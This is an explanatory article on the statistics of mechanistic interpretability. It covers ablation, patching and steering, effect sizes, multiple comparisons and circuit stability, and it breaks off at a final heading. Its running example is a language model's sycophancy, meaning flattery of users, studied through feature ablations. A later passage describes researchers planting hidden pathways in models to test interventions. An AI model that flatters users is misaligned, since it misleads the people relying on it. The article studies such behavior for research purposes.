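# Small but detectable effects inside AI models, and whether they justify safety conclusions

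## What does it mean to say that part of a model carries a behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute and how they work together to produce its output. Developers design a language model's training but not the computation that results from it, so researchers have to work out that computation afterwards. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher changes part of the model while it runs, leaves everything else alone, and measures any change in the output. If the output changes, researchers often write that the part "encodes", "mediates" or "controls" a behavior, which can easily lead to a claim about whether the model is safe. Those verbs cover several quite different claims, and a single measurement rarely supports them all.

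### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

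h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h is the stream and the other two terms are what the layer's two blocks contribute. The attention block consists of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

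Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution. But later layers take the altered total as input, so removing one contribution also changes what they add.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron, which is a single number in one of these vectors. None of these matches human concepts well. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads match concepts no better. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations (the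 values the vectors take) and using only a few directions at a time. A feature is such a direction, taken to stand for one concept.

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features at a time. It converts an activation vector h into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimizes

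‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so that the first term punishes bad copies, the second punishes heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Someone, or more often another language model, then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name.

"The flattery feature" is shorthand for "a direction that tends to be active on flattering text", and the name deserves some suspicion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different sets of features can score about equally well on an SAE's training objective, so a good score does not show that the SAE has found the concepts the model works with. Even a feature that does track a concept may be only one of several places where the model represents it.

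### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on another input. The choice matters because the component's output is never exactly zero in normal use. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, but generally prefer the output on a well-chosen second prompt to either.

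That last option is a case of activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. In their example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's output with its saved value. If the model's output shifts towards "Paris", that component handles something about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and both ask for a location, so this test will not identify components that deal only with those facts. A different pair of prompts would identify different components.

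The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore a behavior, and copying the other way tests whether the behavior breaks without it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components, A or B, can trigger the output, corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works. An experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that A plays no part. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so an experimenter who ran only the restoring test would make the same mistake.

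Steering adds a direction to the model's activations as it runs, or subtracts it, with a multiplier that sets the strength. If the model grows more flattering as the multiplier rises, the direction can be used to control flattery. Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the direction without steering.

The same formula measures the effect of all three interventions. Mueller and colleagues define the effect on an outcome m as m in the normal run minus m in the run with the intervention, and researchers usually average this difference over many prompts.

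### What researchers measure

The outcome m comes in several forms, and they are not interchangeable.

Next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. If the average loss over a large body of text rises by 0.01 nats, the model typically gave the right token about 1% less probability than before (a relative drop, not one percentage point). A component that matters only for flattery will hardly affect this average, because the average covers all kinds of text and very little of it is flattering.

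Logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival answer. Raising e to that power gives the ratio of the two probabilities. In the name-completion task that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines, the average difference of about 3.5 means the model favors the right name by roughly 33 to 1. If a component boosts both answers equally, its effect cancels out, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, because components add to logits in fairly steady steps, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, an intervention that merely damages the model can make it less confident in a wrong answer, which this measure would show as an improvement.

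Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the intervention. If P is the original distribution and Q the altered one, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P/Q). It is zero only if P and Q are identical, and both intended and unintended changes increase it.

The rate of a behavior is the share of answers, over many prompts, that a human or automated judge marks as showing it. This is usually the number people care about for safety. But each answer counts only as yes or no, so a component may make hundreds of answers more flattering without changing the rate, if none of them moves from no to yes.

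The choice of measure can change the finding. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched the small model GPT-2 for two attention heads known to work against the correct answer. Using the same kind of prompts, they found both heads when they measured logit difference but only one when they measured probability.

### How large, and how sure

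Effect size is how much an intervention changes an outcome, regardless of the number of trials. Detectability is how reliably an experiment can distinguish that change from zero, and it grows with the number of independent trials. People often confuse the two, partly because the word "significant" is used for both.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, complains that intervention experiments usually end in a single number with no statement of uncertainty, and proposes separating the quantity that an experiment estimates, an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions, from the interval around the estimate. More trials shrink the interval but don't change the quantity. If ablating a component lowers a rate by one percentage point, the effect is the same size whether the researcher tries a hundred prompts or a hundred thousand, but only the larger experiment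 has much chance of detecting it. Drawing prompts from a different population or using a harsher intervention does change the quantity, so an effect size means little without a description of the prompts and the intervention.

### A feature that removes one twentieth of the flattery

Suppose a chatbot gives flattering answers to 20% of test prompts. A researcher ablates one SAE feature labeled "flattery", reruns the same prompts, and finds a rate of 19%. Suppose too that there were enough prompts to rule out chance.

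The ablation lowers the rate of flattering answers from 20% to 19%, a drop of one percentage point, or one twentieth of the behavior. The necessity score defined by Barez and colleagues is likewise 1 − 0.19/0.20 = 0.05, where a score of 1 would mean that the behavior vanished. This is a net change, so the ablation may have removed flattery from one answer in a hundred and changed no others, or removed it from six and introduced it in five others.

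The numbers above are invented, but *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses this design to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It ablates the top sycophancy feature at each layer and uses the drop in the sycophancy rate to choose which layer to examine.

What may the researcher with the 19% now say? There are at least five candidates, in rising order of strength:

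1. The component has some effect on the behavior.
2. The effect is specific to the component's content.
3. The component accounts for much of the behavior.
4. The behavior depends on the component across settings.
5. Changing or watching the component makes the model safer.

The experiment supports the claim that there is some effect. Using enough prompts makes the evidence for that claim very strong, but doesn't strengthen the evidence for the other four claims.

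Specificity matters because removing almost any direction disturbs a model a little, and a slightly disturbed model might write blander, less flattering answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues, for a related class of experiments, that researchers must subtract whatever part of an effect does not depend on content, since only the remainder bears on the claim. Here that requires a null baseline, the effect of a comparable intervention without the content, such as ablating a random direction of matched strength. If that also brings the rate down to 19%, the label "flattery" does not explain the drop. The effect should also fall mainly on flattery. Barez and colleagues measure this by dividing the effect on the target behavior by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviors. If the ablation moved flattery and four control behaviors by one point each, the score would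 be only 0.2. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly cautions that an attention head may matter under ablation, and researchers may be able to decode information from it, without its having the role they propose for it.

The flattery feature's score of 0.05 suggests that it accounts for little of the behavior. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a clearly much larger effect: patching just four attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, cut the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The test used only examples on which the model had been sycophantic, so it does not show how far the rate would fall on ordinary prompts. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) finds that the ten leading heads in a layer jointly account for only 1.6–4.4% of the whole layer's causal effect, and concludes that the model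 spreads sycophancy over many parts. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one (self-repair), so the flattery feature might do more than 0.05 suggests, although the experiment gives no reason to think it does.

Showing that a behavior depends on the same part of a model across settings requires testing other prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results hold only for the prompts used to produce them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If intervening at some point in the model changes refusal, the experiment shows that effect only under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards). If the flattery prompts all asked for comments on student essays, the one-point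 drop is weak evidence about medical advice or a conversation of two hundred turns. Mueller and colleagues observe that studies seldom measure this kind of generality, because it requires test data from outside the original distribution, which someone may have to assemble by hand.

The safety claim concerns an outcome that the experiment didn't measure. A chatbot that flatters 19% of the time is not noticeably safer than one that flatters 20% of the time, and the ablation may also have weakened other behavior, such as deserved encouragement. Barez and colleagues add that even a correctly identified and causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behavior. Monitoring a component is slightly different, because a feature could be an excellent warning sign of flattery while contributing almost nothing to it, just as a barometer can warn of storms without causing them.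 A monitor built on that feature might be useful despite the tiny ablation effect, but the evidence for that would be its record of hits and false alarms, which the drop from 20% to 19% does not measure.

Researchers can easily slip from one of these claims to a stronger one, and apparently often do. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the method supported. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable results.

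## Why can a tiny effect be statistically certain?

Effects become easier to detect as the number of independent prompts grows, so a researcher who uses enough prompts can be sure of almost any effect that isn't exactly zero, even one too small to matter.

### One percentage point at three sample sizes

Take the chatbot whose rate of flattering answers falls from 20% to 19% when a researcher ablates the flattery feature. Suppose for now that the researcher tests the normal model on one random set of n prompts and the ablated model on a separate set of n. Another draw of prompts would have given slightly different rates. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, and for the difference between the two rates it is

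SE = √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.81) / n]

The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a hundred times as many prompts makes the z-score ten times as large for the same difference.

| Prompts per condition | Drop | Standard error | z | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 point | 4.0 points | 0.25 | 0.80 | −6.8 to 8.8 points |
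| 20,000 | 1 point | 0.40 points | 2.5 | 0.012 | 0.2 to 1.8 points |
| 200,000 | 1 point | 0.13 points | 8.0 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.75 to 1.25 points |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the ablation had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which means a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. The p-value is not the probability that the ablation has no effect, and it does not measure the effect's size. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured difference to 1.96 above it, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The interval is usually more informative than the p-value because it is in percentage points. For 200 prompts, it ranges from a reduction in flattery of nearly half to an increase of a third, so the non-significant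 result does not show that the ablation had no effect.

When an effect is small, significant results from small samples also exaggerate it. With 200 prompts per condition, a measured drop must be at least about 8 points to be significant, so if the true drop is one point, any significant drop will overstate it roughly eightfold or more. A researcher needs about 25,000 prompts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point drop. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes a calculator for planning sample sizes.

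In practice, the researcher would run the same prompts through both versions of the model, which changes the calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the difference on each question separately, because some questions are hard for both versions and taking the difference cancels that shared variation. Suppose there are 20,000 prompts. If the ablation removes flattery from one answer in a hundred and changes no others, the paired z-score is about 14. If it removes flattery from six answers in a hundred and introduces it in five others, the z-score is about 4.3. The net effect is one percentage point in both cases, so a z-score is a poor guide to importance even when two experiments use the same number of prompts.

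### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these standard errors assume that the prompts are independent, but researchers rarely write 20,000 unrelated prompts. They are more likely to write 200 templates ("What do you think of my essay about …?") and fill each one in 100 ways. If a template tends to draw flattery from the model, most of its versions will too, so the hundredth version adds little information beyond the first ten.

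The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance. For m prompts per template and a correlation ρ between answers from the same template, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

where 0.05 is an assumed and fairly mild correlation. The 20,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. Going back to separate sets of prompts for the two conditions, z falls from 2.5 to about 1, and the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 2.9 points. Filling each template in a thousand ways instead of a hundred would raise z only to about 1.1. The researcher needs more templates, or should at least use the same templates in both conditions and analyze the differences within each.

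Miller measured the problem on three evaluations of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions carried about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which poses the same math problems in many languages, but only 1.10 for another reading test. Because the correction can be large or almost nothing, researchers have to calculate it each time. Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster, as do the activations at neighboring tokens of one answer, which tend to be very similar.

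*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that holds for interpretability experiments too, a reported z-score of 2.5 should really be between 1.0 and 1.5.

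### Searching thousands of components

At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of components that have no effect will give a false positive. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so if none of them affected flattery, testing them all would still produce about seven significant results on average. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, for which the same calculation gives about 1,600 false positives, and warns that false positives will dominate naive analyses.

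The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 32,000 features, p must be below about 0.0000016, or z above about 4.8. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5%. The flattery feature would fail this test with 20,000 independent prompts per condition and pass it easily with 200,000. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/K, where K is the number of tests, then the next smallest with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on until a test fails.

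A few false positives may be acceptable when a researcher is looking for promising features to study further. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the features it keeps. Suppose the limit is 5% and 400 of the 32,000 features have p-values below 0.000625. Chance alone would produce about 20 p-values that low, which is 5% of 400, so the procedure keeps all 400 features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes another way to control that share, called knockoffs. This method pairs each feature with a synthetic decoy and tests whether the real feature is more strongly related to the outcome than its decoy.

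These corrections work only if K includes unreported tests. *evalci* therefore corrects across every comparison, not only those a user might be tempted to publish.

Searching through many features also inflates the apparent size of an effect. If 1,000 features with no effect were each tested on fresh sets of 20,000 prompts per condition, the largest drop would typically be about 1.3 points, which is more than the flattery feature's real drop. Asiaee notes that an interval for the best-looking of many candidates is too optimistic unless it allows for the search. Choosing the feature on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another avoids the problem.

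### Certain, and smaller than anyone cares about

A significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero, which is often the wrong thing to check. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) complains that scientists often treat a non-significant result as evidence that there is no effect, and describes a test that can support something close to that conclusion.

The researcher first sets the smallest effect of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with lower back pain rate their pain by marking a 100-millimeter line. They say they feel slightly better once the mark has shifted by about 9 millimeters, so a treatment that shifts it less has arguably not helped them. For the chatbot, suppose a change of less than 2 percentage points in either direction would not affect what the developer does.

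The researcher then runs two one-sided tests. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that the researcher first assumes the true difference is above the upper limit and tries to refute that, then assumes it is below the lower limit and tries to refute that too. If the researcher can reject both assumptions at the 5% level, the effect is practically equivalent to zero. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 points.

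With 200,000 independent prompts per condition, the 90% interval for the drop in flattery is about 0.8 to 1.2 points. This excludes zero, so the effect is statistically certain, but the whole interval is below 2 points, the smallest drop the developer cares about. With 20,000 prompts from 200 templates, the interval is −0.6 to 2.6 points. That range includes both zero and 2, so the experiment doesn't establish that flattery dropped or that any drop is smaller than 2 points.

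*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, was designed to be equally hard in both languages. Its makers fixed an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points to match the tolerance of their difficulty levels. All 12 models that they could usefully test scored equivalently by this standard, although a paired significance test detected a difference between the languages for four of them, of up to 4.8 points. The margin suits the benchmark's purpose, but someone deciding whether to deploy a model in Korea might well care about a difference of 4.8 points. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can make almost any effect look negligible.

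Equivalence tests can also make a null result useful by putting an upper limit on the effect. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether their internal computation had been altered, sometimes after an intervention and sometimes after a sham run that altered nothing. The score is the probability that a model gives a stronger "yes" after an intervention than after a sham, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 11,216 paired trials the models scored about 0.5007, and the equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.0015. With only fifty pairs, the difference might also have been non-significant, but the test could not have ruled out a useful ability. The limit applies only to the yes-or-no answers. One model gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence separated interventions from shams with a score of 0.647.

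### Averages that hide opposite effects

Everything so far concerns an average over prompts, and different effects on individual prompts can produce the same average. An average drop of one point could come from a one-point drop on every prompt. If half the prompts are about essays and half about medicine, it could also come from a six-point drop on the essay questions and a four-point rise on the medicine questions. With 200,000 prompts per condition, the z-score would still be about 8, so the researcher would have very strong evidence for a one-point average drop even though neither kind of question changed by that amount.

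*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports two cases from its author's own research. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important for a task in which the model completes a sentence by choosing between two names. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the prompt introduced the names in one order. In the second, which involved steering a model's stated views on gun rights, the average response rose smoothly with steering strength, but the steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of individual examples.

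The author recommends reporting the variance beside the mean, but admits this gives only a partial picture. A high variance shows that prompts respond differently, but not why. Splitting the prompts into groups may reveal the reason, but a researcher who tries enough splits will find a striking pattern by chance. It is safer to name the important groups before running the experiment. For a safety claim, these would include the kinds of prompts on which the behavior does the most harm.

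### How much do discovered circuits change?

Interpretability researchers often report a circuit, a set of components and connections between them ("edges") that are supposed to produce a behavior. A typical discovery algorithm estimates the effect of every edge, averages the estimates over many prompts, and keeps the edges that pass a cutoff. Small errors in the averages can push edges across the cutoff, so the circuit may be much less stable than the averages.

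In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They used three standard tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, matching a verb to its subject, and predicting a year later than a given one. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

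Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times and reran the whole procedure each time. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling probably gave the lowest figure because it leaves out over a third of the distinct prompts each time. The researchers tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above their average of 0.56.

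Changing the method reduced the overlap with the median circuit more than changing the data did. In the chat version of Llama, a different way of averaging and ablating reduced the overlap to 0.086 on the year task. Another variant had an overlap of 0.071 on the name task. That comparison deserves less weight because all the circuits for that task explained the full model poorly, disagreeing with it on about 70 to 80% of prompts. The overlaps on the verb task were much higher, at 0.53 or above.

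Different circuits need not mean different computations, since a model may have several routes to the same answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models from the open Pythia family. The models had to continue a repeated sequence (after A B C D … A B C comes D), and only the tokens' frequency in the training data varied. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, three for each combination of model and frequency band. Circuits for the same band overlapped more than circuits for different bands by only 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard scale, but the 95% interval excluded zero in every model. This difference alone does not show that models handle rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

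Their further tests count against that reading. They took the edges found for only one band and added them to the core that all bands shared. These edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. The remaining advantage on their own band was statistically significant but only 0.016 to 0.029 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. It was no longer significant when the researchers ablated edges by substituting average activations instead of activations from another input. The large sample had apparently made a side effect of the ablation method detectable. A smaller real advantage may remain, because the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

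The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. Using GPT-2 small and the name-completion task, the study combined published options for the ablation, the metric, the cutoff and other choices into 15,840 analyses specified in advance, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behavior lies and how many components it involves.

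Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behavior in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still differed. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced the overall disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Using more prompts would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement, and an error bar that reflects only the choice of prompts would leave out most of the uncertainty.

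Mahale also replies to Bayat Makou and colleagues. If the circuits were different routes to the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This argument has some force, but about a third of the circuits had just ten of a possible 32,491 edges, and many analysts would reject circuits that small as explanations. The two findings can also both be true, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept their main discovery method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the method and used a different task and model. Mahale's circuits are not arbitrary either, since at a fixed size, statements based on them disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

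Researchers can reduce the instability that comes from the data. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proposes rerunning discovery on 1,000 random subsamples of the prompts and keeping only the components that almost all the runs select. The method guarantees that those components stay in the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces up to a stated number of prompts. On three GPT-2 tasks, the resulting circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38 to 75% fewer edges. The guarantee assumes a fixed discovery algorithm, so it doesn't cover the choices that Mahale varied.

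### Looking at the results before the end

Researchers often check an experiment while it runs and stop when the result looks clear, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the sample size was fixed beforehand. If a researcher checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Someone who keeps adding prompts and checking will eventually find a significant effect even where none exists.

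Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however many the researcher looks at. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, which makes each interval wider than an ordinary 95% interval. It allows 6 × 0.05/(π²n²) at the nth observation, which adds up to 5% over all n.

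A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the effect, a gambler bets against it at odds that would be fair if that value were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the researcher can discard any value where that happens. The remaining values form an interval that narrows quickly when the measurements vary little. Asiaee tested a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small by restoring its activations in a corrupted run, which recovered 97% of the normal behavior on average. Establishing that the true average was at least 90% took 102 samples with the betting method and 1,875 with the simpler one.

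This makes it legitimate to stop early or continue until the answer is clear, but it cannot show that the researcher chose a sensible metric or intervention. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a pruned image classifier matched the original network 99% of the time when the test swapped about a tenth of its internal units between images, but 69% of the time when the test swapped half.

### What does one point mean?

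The usual advice to put practical significance before statistical significance fits interpretability well. Researchers can easily run many prompts, and the parts of a network are so interconnected that almost any two quantities in it are at least slightly related. A small p-value therefore often shows little more than that the researcher collected a lot of data. On this view, researchers studying the flattery feature should first ask whether anyone would notice a drop of one point.

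A raw effect size depends on many things besides the component. A drop of one percentage point is a twentieth of the behavior if the rate starts at 20%, but half of it if the rate starts at 2%. Doubling the steering strength may double the effect of the same direction. A feature may correlate only weakly with a judge's flattery score at single tokens but much more strongly when averaged over whole answers, because averaging removes noise. Even one twentieth may be a lot for one feature among 32,000, since twenty such features would account for all the flattery if their effects added up.

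A tiny effect can still look substantial after researchers divide it by the variation in the data, as they often do to make studies comparable. The home-band advantage that Bayat Makou and colleagues found reached 0.51 standard deviations in one model, a medium-sized effect by a common rule of thumb. But the advantage did not exceed 0.029 in accuracy in any model. The standardized figure was that high partly because the accuracies varied so little.

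An effect size is hard to interpret without knowing the starting rate, the strength of the intervention, and the result for a null baseline such as a random direction.

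## How much of an effect comes from the component and how much from disturbing the model?

Every intervention changes a model in two ways. It adds or removes content, such as information about which name a prompt mentioned, and it shifts the activations, possibly to values that never occur in normal use. Later layers were trained on normal activations, so unusual ones can alter the output regardless of the content. Either change could therefore explain the drop in flattery from 20% to 19%. Researchers try to separate the two by choosing a less disruptive replacement for the component, or by measuring the effect of a comparable disturbance that doesn't add or remove the content.

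### What to put in the component's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of a component's information "deletion" and the effect of the replacement output "spoofing". Suppose an attention head carries the name Mary to the end of a sentence, and a researcher replaces its output with its output on a sentence about Susan. The model loses the information about Mary and gains false information about Susan. A replacement that points to no particular name can still conflict with the information from other heads, and training did not prepare the later layers for that conflict.

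The common methods differ in what they replace the component with. The last column of the table compares their effects with those of optimal ablation, Li and Janson's proposed method. Each figure is the median over the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task.

| Ablation | Replacement | What later layers still receive | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this effect |
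|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Nothing from the component | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average output over many inputs | Whatever is the same across those inputs | 33.0% |
| Resample | Output on a random other input | A normal output with the wrong content | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Output on a closely matched prompt | Whatever the two prompts share | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | A constant that fits well with the other components | 100% |

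Optimal ablation searches for the constant a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[loss(model with the component set to a, original model)]

where E is the average over prompts. A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, so the deletion is complete. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they can't do less damage than the best constant. Resample ablation inserts a random value unrelated to the prompt. Its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be below the minimum either. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from these methods is spoofing. By that accounting, spoofing causes almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect for the median component.

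But the least damaging replacement can hide a real effect. *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, but mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose every test prompt invites flattery and the flattery feature is about equally active on all of them. Mean ablation would then barely change the feature, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Optimal ablation could lead to the same mistake, because the least damaging constant may be close to the feature's usual value.

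*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also shows how the choice of ablation method can affect a comparison. In preliminary tests, mean ablation of heads linked to reasoning lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, and mean ablation of a comparison set lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers therefore used zero ablation, a deliberately aggressive way to test what happens when the heads are completely off. That is a reasonable question, but the larger disturbance makes it harder to say what the heads contribute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

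Sometimes the choice of replacement hardly matters. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on the math test GSM8K by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. The choice of replacement is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one from the selected heads.

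An intervention can also change something other than the component it was meant to test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audits existing code that was meant to switch off single attention heads in GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed its heads' outputs together, so it removed a bit of every head. On a task where the model repeats a sequence of words, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

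With the correct ablation, Huang chose five heads on one half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers, so disturbing any head at that depth does not explain the result. The heads may still not be specific to copying. Removing them also hurt arithmetic, and the effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger. Random heads showed a gap at least that large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The same test did find specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same type.

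### When unusual activations mislead

An intervention can produce an abnormal activation even when the replacement values come from real activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric argument for this. Suppose a model's normal activations have two coordinates and fill a disk of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disk, although each coordinate is within its normal range. They also measured three common techniques in real models, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and found that all three moved activations away from their normal distribution.

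Shifting a model's activations can be harmless if later layers ignore the direction of the shift. It can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on normal inputs. If that pathway produces the answer the researcher expected, the experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions. They could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of the hidden pathways by switching those pathways off.

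On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance between an altered activation and the nearest normal one was a poor warning sign that an intervention had worked through the wrong pathway. Wrong-pathway successes were farther from normal activations than genuine ones in only 21 to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of pathway, while guessing would give 50%. Forcing the neurons in later layers back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked much better. But this test was unreliable when every neuron in the hidden pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

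The problem may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a grammar task. That intervention isn't typical, because Liu and Chen designed it to search for an effect outside the directions that carry most of the relevant information. Their check for out-of-range neurons would also miss pathways that stay within normal ranges.

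### The size-matched null

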